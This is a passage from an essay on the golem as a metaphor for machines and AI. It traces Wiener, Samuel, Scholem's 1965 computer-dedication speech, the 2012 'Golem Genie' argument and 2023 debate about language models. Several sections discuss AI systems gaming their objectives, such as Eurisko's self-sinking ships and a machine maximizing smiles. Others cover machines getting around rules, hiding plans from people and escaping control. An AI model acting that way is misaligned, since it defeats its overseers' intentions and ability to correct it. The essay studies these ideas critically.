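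Adding the cities to the score would fix this case, but the programmers would still have to think of everything else they wanted to keep. In an ordinary war, they would learn some of it from experience. Wiener argued in 1960 that nuclear war doesn't allow this, because by the time the programmers had enough experience to program the machine properly, humanity would probably be "already wiped out". They would have to rely on war games, whose rules always lag behind real conditions.

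Wiener had no direct evidence that anyone planned to give a learning machine this job. In the book, he says only that he knows of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was considering it. He says he would be very surprised if nobody was in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report published less than a month before his death. He adds that he would prefer a system that works out what would happen if people pressed the button under many different circumstances and tells them when not to press it.

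Wiener also argues that humanity has survived its careless goals mostly because it was too weak to achieve them fully. For example, "prolong life" was a sound rule for doctors when they could do little against disease. Then he had dinner with a group of doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, who talked about curing old age. If they succeeded, he thought, applying the same rule to everyone would be a disaster, and doctors would have to decide who died. That prediction is debatable, since longer lives might not overwhelm society as he assumed. Even if he was wrong about that, a goal that worked well for a weak agent, human or machine, may be a bad one for a strong agent.

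### Turning back in time

People rarely state their wishes in full, and usually it doesn't matter. Wiener explains that they achieve most of what they want through feedback: they compare each stage with what they expected, and change course or turn back when something looks wrong. If engineers instead build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, the original instruction has to be right. Wiener writes that he would hate to be the first passenger in a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab before it hit a tree.

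The owners of a fast machine can have the power to stop it but learn too late that they should. In the 1960 article, Wiener compares this problem to ataxia, a disorder in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they can't sense their body's position. He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Even if the right spell had been somewhere in his master's library, the apprentice in Goethe's poem could have drowned while looking it up.

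The rabbi in Arnold's Chelm story had a related problem. He had a sure way to end the golem's life, but he noticed its growth only when he could no longer reach the letter.

Wiener wanted people to stay involved throughout. For machine translation, he proposed an expert translator who would teach the machine by correcting its exercises or by choosing among several versions of each sentence. He also suggested a test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, a second translates it back, and a person who knows English judges whether the meaning is the same. He thought machines that diagnosed patients without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. His caution about translation is dated, since software now translates a great deal of text that no expert checks, but his reason for it has held up better. A machine can learn checkers unaided because the rules determine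 who has won, but a human reader has to judge whether a translation is good.

At the time, many people trusted *failsafe* devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. A pump, for example, might empty itself instead of exploding. Wiener accepts that these devices are useful against a danger engineers already understand, but thinks they do little against one that nobody has recognized. The pump's designer has to know that pressure can burst it. This objection applies less to the handle in the car, because the passenger can use it against a danger the designer never imagined. But the passenger still has to notice the danger in time, so even a general stop control depends on the kind of feedback Wiener was asking for.

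### Gadget worshipers

Wiener blames much of the danger on a type of manager or engineer he calls the *gadget worshiper*, found in both capitalist and communist countries. This person is impatient with human unreliability, surrounds himself with meek subordinates, and is delighted to discover that machines can replace them. Wiener describes the ideal new subordinate as efficient, subservient, fast and "never talking back". More than a century earlier, Weisel had similarly praised a clay servant that never tired and never answered when scolded. Wiener's own model is the slave of Aladdin's lamp, who doesn't ask for even one day off a week, whereas Weisel's golem had the Sabbath off.

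Wiener argues against this ideal in his 1960 article. He observes that slave owners wanted their slaves to be intelligent enough to help them and also completely submissive. He thinks nobody can fully have both. A clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have directed his master's actions instead of obeying him. Wiener expects the owners of machines to face the same contradiction as the machines become more capable.

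The comparison is suggestive but incomplete, because the Greek had wishes of his own, which a machine may lack. An owner could still lose control to an obedient machine by following its advice because he can no longer judge it. This would be enough to support Wiener's conclusion, though he doesn't make this argument explicitly.

Gadget worshipers also want to escape responsibility. Wiener gives examples of people who find ways to avoid feeling responsible for a death. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. A firing squad gets some blank cartridges among the live ones, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. The Nazi official Adolf Eichmann put the responsibility on his superiors. Wiener expects the official who starts the next atomic war to soothe his conscience in a similar way, and a machine that nobody fully understands but everyone believes to be objective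 would help him do it.

David Johnson and Arthur Kobler expressed the same worry in a Science article that Burck cites. They thought computers encouraged people to give up responsibility because the machines produce neat, decisive answers without hesitation. Burck considers their case one-sided. He argues that businesses have good reason not to hand their judgment to a computer, because a company that did would soon lose out to smarter competitors. That is reasonable for a company that loses money on a bad decision and can learn from it, but it doesn't apply to the decision to start a nuclear war, which leaves no time for a competitor to do better.

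### Samuel's reply

In the 1960 article, Wiener argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and he used Samuel's program as evidence. He was responding to a common assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, from which people inferred that it must always remain under human control.

Samuel replied in *Science* in September of the same year. In extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he defends the assumption. "A machine is not a genie," he writes, and it has no will. He argues that a machine produces only what people put into it, except when it malfunctions. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion too.

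Samuel was right that his program didn't want anything, and his reply usefully corrects some of Wiener's language. In the 1949 draft, which Vice quotes, Wiener wrote of machines' "possible defiance of our wishes" and of genies who have no reason to be well disposed to us. Those phrases do sound as if machines have a will, but the main argument of the 1960 article doesn't depend on one. The bottle factory ruins its owner because it does what he programmed it to do, faster than he can follow.

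The claim that only what people put into a program can come out of it is true, or close enough, if it means that every move follows from the program and its data. But control depends on the programmer knowing what will come out, and in that sense the claim is false. Samuel had shown this himself when he lost to his own checkers program, even though he had put in every rule. A person can know all the rules of a game and not know the best move, because working out the consequences is the hard part.

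Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions concedes even more. A program built to win at checkers may derive the goal of sacrificing a piece, which its programmer never specified. Similarly, a machine built to win a war game on points may derive the goal of sacrificing its own side's cities. Both goals follow from the programmer's instructions, as Samuel says they must. Wiener's disaster comes about in exactly this way, although Samuel finds the dependence on instructions reassuring.

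Samuel ends by offering a choice between magic and an illusory human will, but this choice is less awkward for his opponents than he supposes. The prominent AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon accepted something close to the second option. Burck reports their view that a person is no more or less determined than a computer, since genes supply the first program and experience supplies the rest. If that is right, being programmed doesn't prevent anything from acting on its own purposes.

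Samuel held to his position. In 1962 he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man" (Samuel, 1962). Two years later he told Burck that machines would one day modify their own rules and design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how, so people would stay in control. He acknowledged an "apparent exception" in which a machine as complex as the brain, with connections that strengthened with success, might act independently. But he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

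Burck also cites other people's estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. His own figures don't support this. Ten billion cells with an average of 100 connections each would cost about $10.5 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be roughly $1 trillion, a millionth of that estimate.

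The exception came to matter more than the rule, because today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. These are not copies of the brain, but they acquire their abilities by adjusting the strength of a very large number of connections. Their programmers don't write out the steps that lead to an answer, although Samuel assumed programmers always would. They write the training procedure and choose the data and the measure of success, and they often have to study the finished system to find out how it works.

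Wiener and Samuel were closer to agreeing about blame. Samuel argued that a machine's purposes come from people, and in the 1964 interview Wiener said that machines obviously wouldn't declare war "unless we create a setup by which they will". When the interviewer asked about machines smarter than their makers, he answered that if they destroyed us, it would be suicide, not assassination.

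## Gershom Scholem names a computer Golem

On June 17, 1965, the year after Wiener's book came out, Gershom Scholem spoke at the dedication of a new computer at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot, Israel. He had written to Chaim Pekeris, the mathematician in charge of the project, and suggested calling it Golem Aleph, or Golem number one. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Pekeris agreed on the condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name.

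Wiener had put the golem in his title but left out the legend. Scholem, an expert on the legend, told it to the guests and then compared the clay golem with the computer point by point. Lilla's *Ignorance and Bliss* wrongly dates the speech to 1969. Forester (2025) gives the right date in a sermon but wrongly calls Golem Aleph the first computer created in Israel.

### WEIZAC and its successor

The Weizmann Institute built Israel's first computer, WEIZAC (Weizmann Automatic Computer), in 1954 and 1955. *WEIZAC Computer, 1955*, an entry in the online engineering history ETHW, calls it the first digital electronic computer constructed in the Middle East. Pekeris had proposed it to an advisory committee that included Albert Einstein. According to the institute's *The Weizac Days*, Einstein objected that computers were experimental and very expensive, but eventually approved.

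The engineer Gerald Estrin led the construction. He and his wife Thelma, also an electrical engineer, had spent three years at Princeton working with John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design most later computers follow. JTA's *Remembering Israel's First Computer* (2004) reports that von Neumann gave them the complete plans for the Princeton machine to take to Israel.

WEIZAC cost about $50,000, roughly a fifth of the institute's annual budget. For six years it was the only working computer in the country, and scientists used it to study tides and earthquakes. A 1955 newspaper claimed that it had four times the memory of the Princeton computer it was modeled on. Its size is less certain. One National Library of Israel article says it filled a large auditorium, while another, *WEIZAC and GOLEM*, compares it to a wall closet.

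People already called such machines "electronic brains". Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology* quotes an admirer who thought WEIZAC worked 250,000 times as fast as the human brain and that it cut jobs from tens of thousands of working hours to hundreds, a factor of about a hundred.

By 1959 WEIZAC's parts were wearing out. The institute completed a replacement in 1963 and had retired WEIZAC by the following year. A JTA news report on the new machine's first day of use puts its cost at $800,000, sixteen times that of WEIZAC. The designers started from the Illinois Computer, an American model accurate to 13 decimal places, and reached 19 places at the same speed. Pekeris's department wanted this millionfold gain in precision for plotting ocean tides and currents. Pekeris was already planning a "Super Golem" for problems the Golem couldn't solve, such as predicting the next day's weather.

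The name had been in print for about eighteen months when Scholem defended it in his speech. A headline in the newspaper Maariv on December 30, 1963, announced preparations in Rehovot for presenting "Golem B". Either a second machine was already on the way or the newspaper numbered the machines differently.

### The rabbi's descendants

Scholem linked the computer to the Maharal through three Jewish scientists. Schwartz (2023), in *Robots Get Religion*, records a panel discussion at which the writer Judith Shulevitz read the passage aloud. Scholem calls the Maharal the actual ancestor of Theodore von Kármán, who had died two years earlier, and recalls that von Kármán was extremely proud of the connection and regarded the rabbi as the family's first genius of applied mathematics. Scholem then names von Neumann and Wiener, who had also died by 1965, as the rabbi's *spiritual* descendants and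 says they contributed more than anyone to the magic behind the modern golem.

This passage probably did much to spread the idea that several pioneers of computing counted themselves descendants of the Maharal. Scholem named three men but attributed a claim of actual descent only to von Kármán, an expert on aerodynamics whose link with computing is indirect. Collet mentions that he advised the young von Neumann on his studies in Berlin.

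The evidence that von Kármán himself descended from the Maharal is also weak. Scholem was recalling what von Kármán believed, and that belief may have been mistaken. Collet states the descent as a fact without citing a source, in wording so close to Scholem's that it likely came from the speech. Wikipedia's *Theodore von Kármán* lists the Maharal among his ancestors, citing what appears to be a memoir of him as a Fellow of the Royal Society. A memoir would be some evidence, but its author may have been repeating what von Kármán told people. None of these sources lists the generations between the two men.

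The claim could still be true. About twelve generations, at thirty years each, separate a man born in the early sixteenth century from one born in 1881. Twelve generations back, a family tree has 2¹² = 4,096 places, though the same person can fill several of them. The Jewish communities of central Europe were small and married largely among themselves, so a rabbi whose line survived could have very many descendants by the nineteenth century. Aish names several other famous people as descendants of the Maharal, including the founder of Hasidism and the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. Descent from him, even if proven, would therefore do little to explain why von Kármán was good at mathematics.

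Wiener's family had a different tradition, that they descended from the medieval philosopher Maimonides. When Wiener was fifteen, he heard one of his teachers mention this to his father, who confirmed that the story existed but doubted it was true. Collet adds, again without a source, that Wiener later liked to present himself as a spiritual descendant of the Maharal. Wiener may have said so somewhere, or Scholem's compliment, made after Wiener's death, may have been mistaken for Wiener's own claim.

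### The legend as Scholem told it

Scholem told the guests the story of the forgotten Sabbath. In his version, the golem also protects the Jews from attack, and it grows before it rampages through the ghetto.

This version combines Weisel's plot with the growing golem of the Chelm stories and the protector golem of Peretz and Rosenberg. Scholem kept these layers apart in his scholarship, but he told his audience of scientists and dignitaries the version they were likely to know. The speech is therefore not a reliable source for his opinion on how the legend developed.

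According to Collet, Scholem also included the medieval story of Jeremiah and Ben Sira. He found it significant that the words "God is dead", as he read them, first appear in a warning against making golems. The story is uncomfortably apt for a dedication ceremony because the golem in it fears that people will admire the makers too much.

### Twenty-two letters and two digits

Scholem mainly compared the signs on which the two golems are built. The old golem depended on combinations of the 22 Hebrew letters, which the Kabbalists took to be the elements of the world. The new one uses only zero and one, so everything it handles must first be translated into those two signs. Scholem called this system both simpler and more intricate. He described the simplification as "progress" and thought the old Kabbalists would have been glad of it.

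The remark about progress is a joke, but the arithmetic behind the comparison is sound. Four binary digits give 2⁴ = 16 patterns, too few for the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet, while five give 32, which is enough. Any Hebrew text can therefore be written as a string of zeros and ones five times as long, so the three-letter word *emet* takes fifteen digits. The 22 letters make 231 pairs, but the two digits make only one. The binary system is simpler but also more intricate, because all its variety has to come from the length and order of the string.

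The likeness is weaker in explaining why the signs work. For a Kabbalist, God made the world with these particular letters, whereas binary digits are a convention. Engineers settled on them because a circuit can easily be on or off, and some early computers used decimal instead. Collet defends the likeness by arguing that if nature is written in the language of mathematics, as Galileo held, then zero and one are also building stones of the world. But a system of signs that can describe anything need not be what things are made of.

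### The divine name and electricity

Both golems also need something to set them going. According to the National Library of Israel's summary, the legendary golem needs the name of God and the computer needs electric energy.

Collet's summary attributes a better argument to Scholem. The *Shem ha-Meforash*, the divine name fully spelled out and interpreted, animates the old golem with the energy of speech. The electronic golem likewise acts through a system of distinct signs that have been given meanings. On this account, signs in the right order produce action in both golems.

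That is a real resemblance, though a computer needs both electric current and a program to do what the name does alone. Current produces only heat unless there is a program to run, and the program does nothing until the power is on. In Weisel's version, the rabbi had only a slip of parchment to remove to stop the golem.

### Shape, speech and size

Scholem admitted that he could not compare the new golem's shape with a man's. "External beauty has been denied to him," he said, and he hoped to learn in due time what spiritual beauties lurked inside. In Wiener's terms, the computer was an operative image of a person doing sums, not a pictorial one. Scholem made light of this difference, but it separates the computer from nearly the whole tradition, in which the golem has a human body like Adam's. Shulevitz still called the machine "a giant robot" when introducing the speech to the panel, so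 it is evidently hard to imagine a golem without a human form.

Scholem found that both golems lacked speech and what he took speech to be a sign of, which Collet gives as the spontaneity of intelligence. He was applying an idea from his own field, since several Kabbalists had tied speech to the rational soul and denied the golem both. Of his comparisons, this one has dated most, because computers now talk fluently. A strict follower of those Kabbalists would have to grant computers a rational soul. Scholem's wording doesn't require that conclusion, because one can still ask whether fluent speech is a sign of spontaneous intelligence.

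He then pointed out that the golem of Prague had grown, whereas computers could be expected to shrink as engineers improved them. He was right about individual machines, and a phone now does far more than the Golem of Rehovot did. In the Chelm stories, however, the golem gets stronger as it gets bigger, so its owner can judge the danger by looking at it. A computer can become more powerful as it shrinks, so its owner can't judge the danger by its size. Pekeris's plans for a Super Golem were already a step toward this kind of growth.

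### Learning from mistakes

Scholem doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes. He said the new golem "seems to be able, in some ways, to learn and to ...", and congratulated the "modern Kabbalists" on doing better than the ancient ones.

The congratulation is playful, but it rests on what is probably the most important difference in the speech. No golem in the older tales gets better at its work with practice. Weisel's servant does the same chores every week, and Rosenberg's has to be told when a job is finished. Scholem was right to be cautious about how far the computer differed, because learning depends more on the program than on the hardware, and the work JTA describes, plotting tides and currents to 19 decimal places, is calculation rather than learning.

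Wiener had been less optimistic about the ability to learn, which let Samuel's checkers program beat Samuel. Scholem treats learning as a remedy for the golem's defects, and it would remedy some of them. But a learning machine corrects whatever lowers its score on its measure of success. If Rosenberg's golem had been able to learn, and had been scored on the amount of water it delivered, it would have learned to flood the house faster. A golem could judge when the barrels were full enough only if it knew what the rabbi's wife wanted, and Scholem doesn't claim that the new golem could know such things.

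### Scholem's request

Scholem ended by complaining that he had for years asked the Weizmann Institute to set up an Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic, but that it had preferred applied mathematics and its "sinister possibilities". He said the Weizmann Institute had no idea what it was getting into when it chose Pekeris over him.

Scholem resigned himself to the choice of applied mathematics and ended with a wish addressed to "the Golem and its creator", the computer and Pekeris: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world." He was enjoying himself, not making a forecast, and he described no way that a machine for calculating tides could do much harm. But he had just told the guests about a useful servant that nearly wrecked a city because its maker forgot something. In Collet's summary, Scholem hopes the new golem will not escape its creator and spread destruction, because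 it is no wiser than the old one. The National Library of Israel takes the wish as a warning that the computer might otherwise come to a violent end like the golem's, but Scholem was more concerned about the harm it might do to others.

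## The "Golem Genie" argument of 2012

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012) took seriously the possibility Scholem had joked about, that a computer might destroy the world. Both worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. They had posted a summary in November 2011 as *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, the title the chapter kept in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues.

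The chapter starts from the *intelligence explosion*, which I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. In this scenario, a machine that can design better machines improves itself repeatedly until people can no longer stop it from achieving its goals. Muehlhauser and Helm call such a machine a "superoptimizer" because readers tend to associate intelligence with virtues such as honesty. They mean only that it is extremely good at reaching its goals, whatever those are. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will keep making them no matter how many it has already made.

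One response is to give the machine human goals before it becomes too powerful. Muehlhauser and Helm use a thought experiment about a "Golem Genie" to argue that this would be very hard.

### The genie's offer

An unstoppable genie appears to someone and says it will return in fifty years. The person must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce precisely throughout the universe. If the person has none ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone describes to it. Either way, the choice is permanent, and the genie will never make an exception, even to satisfy desires it used to have.

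Muehlhauser and Helm don't number the steps of their argument, but it comes to this:

1. The genie has *superpower*. It can reshape reality, and it will use efficient methods that nobody expected.
2. The genie has *literalness*. It acts on precisely stated rules and values, without common sense.
3. Nobody can correct the genie afterwards.
4. Every moral theory that philosophers have proposed so far has some consequences that most people would find repugnant.
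5. Whichever of these theories the genie receives, it will therefore probably produce a universe that nobody wants.

The fourth step draws on a pattern in philosophy. Many philosophers since Plato had defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that fit the definition but don't seem to be knowledge, and critics have found counterexamples to each new definition since. Muehlhauser and Helm see the same pattern in ethics. One theory implies that people ought to plug themselves into a machine that stimulates pleasure. Another might imply that someone on the way to a promised lunch should not stop to save the victim of a car crash.

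A person could live quite decently by either theory, because the cases where it gives bad answers seldom come up. But the genie is so powerful that if a theory requires it to produce as much of something as possible, it will consider arrangements far beyond anything people could build, including some where the theory is badly wrong. Wiener had made a similar point about doctors and the rule of prolonging life.

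### Maximizing pleasure

Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a genie given this theory to harvest all available resources and fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

As an invented example, suppose a happy person has 100 units of pleasure a year, while the smallest possible mind has one unit but needs only a millionth of the resources. The resources that support one person would then support a million small minds, which would have a million units of pleasure between them, 10,000 times as much as the person. The genie could therefore replace people without disliking them, because they are an inefficient way of producing pleasure.

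Specifying *human* pleasure doesn't solve the problem. Muehlhauser and Helm cite research suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain parts of the brain add to sensations, not a sensation itself. A machine built to maximize this gloss could alter people's brains so that they felt bliss while lying motionless on the ground. If the programmers instead defined pleasure as any reward signal, the machine could go back to making tiny minds, each with its signal turned up as high as possible.

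Other goals have similar problems. A machine that minimized human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One that maximized the satisfaction of desires could rewire people to want something easy to provide, especially since their present desires conflict. A rule such as "do not harm humans" depends on what counts as harm and who counts as human. If the programmers added the rule separately from the machine's goals, the machine would treat it as an obstacle to get around.

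Muehlhauser and Helm also doubt that a machine could safely learn ethics from examples. They quote a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well until someone tried it on new photographs. The original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The story as they quote it has no names or dates, which makes it weak evidence, though the mistake is plausible.

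Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe, but they have also argued that nobody knows how to state human values explicitly. They recommend having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this in 2004 under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they don't know whose wishes the machine should start from, how it should extrapolate them, or how far the results would agree, although a machine that follows its instructions literally would need exact answers to these questions.

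### What the golem contributes

Muehlhauser and Helm explain the name in one sentence. They cite Idel's book for the claim that golems in some stories do exactly as they are told. Their example of an unintended result is a golem that polishes a dish until it is paper-thin, for which they cite Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy novel *Feet of Clay* (1996).

Publishers Weekly's *Feet of Clay* describes the novel's golems as silent, tireless workers. In the opening scene, a factory owner buys a golem from other golems, who tell him on a slate that a golem must work and must have a master. He hesitates because he has heard stories of golems "Going mad and making too many things". L-Space's *APF Chapter 3*, a guide to Pratchett's allusions, connects this line with the story of the Prague golem and the overflowing water barrels.

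The golem that takes orders literally therefore has a precedent in Jewish storytelling, but a late one, in Rosenberg's comic chapters of the early twentieth century. Many of the older golems that Idel studied were given no orders.

Pratchett also seems to have changed what the words in a golem's head do. In Weisel's tale, the shem keeps the golem alive but contains no instructions. A Wikipedia passage quoted in the fan forum thread *Feet of Clay Discussion* says the words in Pratchett's golems both power and program them, and compares the words to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A golem that runs on written rules is a much better model for the genie than Weisel's, which chops wood all week and then flies into a rage.

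The genie's power is foreign to the old stories. Even Emden's ancestor, who feared for the universe, worried about his golem's growth, not about an order he had given it. The genie's permanence has even less basis in them, since golem makers nearly always find a way to unmake their golems, and even the monkey's paw grants a second wish. Muehlhauser and Helm added the permanence themselves to match their view of a machine that has become too powerful to stop.

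Readers expect a genie to twist a wish out of spite. Presenting the genie as a golem makes it less malicious, because a golem has nothing against its master. Readers then have to look for the cause of any disaster in the instruction.

One reader of an online draft still found the genie forced, arguing that the comparison was unnecessary for anyone who understood the word "superoptimizer" and no help to anyone who didn't. Another reader noticed that the genie soon disappears, and that the draft discusses nearly all the moral theories with reference to machines. That is still true of the finished chapter. Both complaints are fair, but the golem adds the idea of harm without ill will, while "superoptimizer" suggests only power.

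Muehlhauser later came across a case that he wished he had included. In 1981 the programmer Douglas Lenat gave his program Eurisko the rules of a war game in which players designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion dollars. Most teams entered a conventional mix of well-defended ships. Eurisko spent the money on a huge number of small ships that had powerful weapons but no defenses and could not move, and Lenat won easily. The next year the rules rewarded agility, so Eurisko had damaged ships sink themselves to bring the fleet's agility back up, and Lenat won again. Because this case actually happened, it supports the argument better than the polished dish does, and it is close to Wiener's fear of a machine that wins a war game by sacrificing its own side.

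### Minsky's servants

In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm quote an earlier warning by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step. Instead, they would express their wishes in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code.

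Minsky thought it dangerous to let any servant, programmed or not, choose the means, because the more methods a servant can choose from, the more likely the master is to discover a misunderstanding too late. His examples are Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. He leaves out the golem with some reason, since an order to fill the water barrels more or less settles the method, and a golem that misunderstands it can only do too much of the same thing. The Golem Genie is dangerous because it is as obedient as a golem but is told to maximize pleasure, an order that leaves the method open and that no rabbi in the legends gave.

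Minsky also doubted that people have clear wishes. He suggested that someone offered three wishes by a genie might well use the first to ask what they wanted most. Muehlhauser and Helm's preferred solution is very close to that wish.

He worried most about programs that make themselves more powerful. It would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. He had just predicted programs that understand people's intentions, so he evidently didn't think such understanding would be enough to make powerful machines safe.

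### How much the thought experiment proves

The philosopher John Danaher discussed the chapter in two articles for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He likes the thought experiment because it conveys urgency and makes readers question their own principles as well as other people's. But he thinks vivid stories can encourage sloppy reasoning, so he restates the argument without the genie. In his version, an entity vastly more powerful than us, with goals that undermine ours, would probably doom us. Any superintelligent AI we create is likely to be such an entity, so it would probably doom us.

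Danaher points out that some people dispute the claim about power because they think it might be possible to build a superintelligent system that cannot act on the world, such as one that only answers questions. The comparison to a genie makes this option easy to overlook, because a genie arrives with its powers already complete, while engineers make many decisions about what an AI system can do as they build it.

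In his second IEET article, Danaher observes that nobody could show that every possible moral theory leads to disaster. He thinks a representative sample is enough to make the plan of simply programming a machine with good values look naive. Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they cannot cover every theory. They list more than a dozen that they haven't examined, including virtue ethics and several kinds of utilitarianism, and invite readers to test them. Their fourth step is therefore a generalization from a few cases. The generalization must also allow exceptions, since they hope that their own preferred theory will pass.

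Danaher is unsure about literalness. He cites the critic Alexander Kruel, whose work suggests to him that developers would stop working on an AI that did bizarre things when following rules. People usually deal with faulty products this way, and it would work if the fault appeared early. But a pleasure-maximizing machine too weak to alter anyone's brain might please people in ordinary ways, such as telling good jokes, so its developers would see nothing wrong until it had more effective means of maximizing pleasure.

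Danaher's most important question is what standard of proof to apply. Philosophers often reject a theory because of a single far-fetched counterexample, and he thinks people who fear superintelligence apply the same standard to machines, wanting to rule out disaster in every physically possible world. He sees a reason for this, since a sufficiently powerful machine might be able to bring about any of those worlds, but he leaves the question open.

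The answer depends on whether anyone can correct the machine. The strict standard makes sense for rules that will be enforced everywhere and forever, but it is far too strict for a system that its developers can retrain next month. Muehlhauser and Helm stipulate that nobody can correct the genie, and they argue that a machine superoptimizer would get around any constraint in its way. A reader who doubts that argument can accept everything they say about moral theories and still reject their conclusion.

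Danaher returned to the standard of evidence in *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters* (Danaher, 2015), which criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for taking AI risk seriously. Sceptical theists hold that human minds are too limited to judge whether God has good reasons for allowing evil. Similar humility about superintelligence can make it hard to say what would count as evidence that a machine was safe.

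Jordi Vallverdú raises a different objection in a short reply printed after the chapter in Eden and colleagues' book. He argues that there are no universal values to find, because every community has its own moral code. He adds that bodies shape emotions and values, so machines with different bodies would have their own ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm had deliberately avoided taking a position on the foundations of morality, and their genie argument doesn't require one. If Vallverdú is right, the genie's offer is even worse than they thought, since most communities would live under someone else's code forever. His objection is a bigger problem for their solution than for the genie argument, because the solution works best if people's wishes converge once they know more.

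### The Singularity Paradox

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, pointed out an oddity in arguments of this kind: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." In his example, a machine ordered to make all people happy could do things that any human would know the order didn't mean. It could lobotomize everyone, give them a daily cocktail of drugs, or use plastic surgery to fix smiles on their faces. It could also kill everyone, since there would then be no unhappy people.

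One reply, which Yampolskiy records, is that a superintelligent machine must by definition have at least as much common sense as an average person, and will act accordingly. This is a serious problem for Muehlhauser and Helm's definition of literalness, in which the genie "recognizes only precise specifications". That wording suggests the genie cannot work out what people mean. But such a genie would be bad at predicting people, and it is hard to see how it could be unstoppable.

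The best answer is that understanding an intention is different from caring about it. Muehlhauser and Helm come close to saying this when they write that skill at achieving goals doesn't make a machine honest or open to moral argument. In the same collection, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and argue that a machine can have it without having human goals. Muehlhauser and Helm also compare a machine evading its rules to a lawyer exploiting loopholes. Such a lawyer usually knows what the legislators intended but works for the client.

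Yampolskiy's machine could likewise predict that people would be horrified by surgically fixed smiles. If its goal counted only smiles, that prediction would give it no reason to stop and might give it a reason to hide the plan. The reply that a superintelligence must have common sense is therefore right about what the machine would know, but the machine might not act on that knowledge.

The distinction shows that a machine could understand people without caring about what they want, but not that this is likely. It also changes the problem. Much of the chapter is about how hard it is to write human values down, but if a machine can already work out what people mean, its makers may not have to write everything down. They still have to get it to act on what it understands. Today's language models usually understand an ordinary request without an exact specification, but that alone doesn't guarantee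 that they will do what the user intended.

The golem is a poor illustration of this version of the problem. Rosenberg's Yossele threw away the fish because he misunderstood a message, so a cleverer golem would have brought them home. A machine that understood the message but had some other goal might still throw them away, and making it cleverer would not help.

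## The golem in public debate about language models since 2023

Muehlhauser and Helm used a golem to discuss machines that did not exist yet. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, writers began calling products that many of their readers had already tried golems. They disagreed about which golem these products resembled, and some welcomed the comparison.

### "Gollem-class" AI

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which became known for its warnings about social media. In their March 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, they proposed the name "Gollem" for systems like ChatGPT. They derived it from GLLMM, the initials of "generative large language multi-modal models" (multi-modal models handle images or sound as well as text).

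The talk opens with a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from failure to control AI at 10 percent or more. Harris and Raskin then summarize the AI apocalypse as a wish that goes wrong: someone wishes to be the richest person, so the AI kills everyone else. They consider this a real concern, but say they haven't come to talk about it. They chose the name because the golem has "emergent capacities that you didn't bake into the inanimate clay", not because it takes wishes literally, as the Golem Genie does.

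They contrast this with the common comparison between AI and electricity. Sending more current through a wire doesn't produce a new ability, but enlarging a language model sometimes does. Their examples include a model that could do arithmetic only once it reached a certain size, and one that learned to answer questions in English and then began answering them in Persian. They also cite tests of whether a model can work out what someone else is thinking. By their account, OpenAI's models had no such ability in 2018, matched a four-year-old in 2020 and came close to a nine-year-old in November 2022, but researchers noticed this only in early 2023, when the models had been in use for some time.

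Some of these jumps may be less sudden than they look. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time. It then gets the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If it improves to 90 percent on each digit, it gets the whole answer right 59 percent of the time. On a test that counts only complete answers, the ability would seem to appear almost suddenly, although accuracy per digit had less than doubled. Surprises are still a worry, because users also need the whole answer.

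The legends only partly support the name. A golem's maker wants the clay to stand up and walk, so those abilities don't surprise him, and in most versions the golem lacks the human ability to speak. The best match, which Harris and Raskin don't mention, is the man whom Jeremiah and Ben Sira made without expecting to, and who then lectured them.

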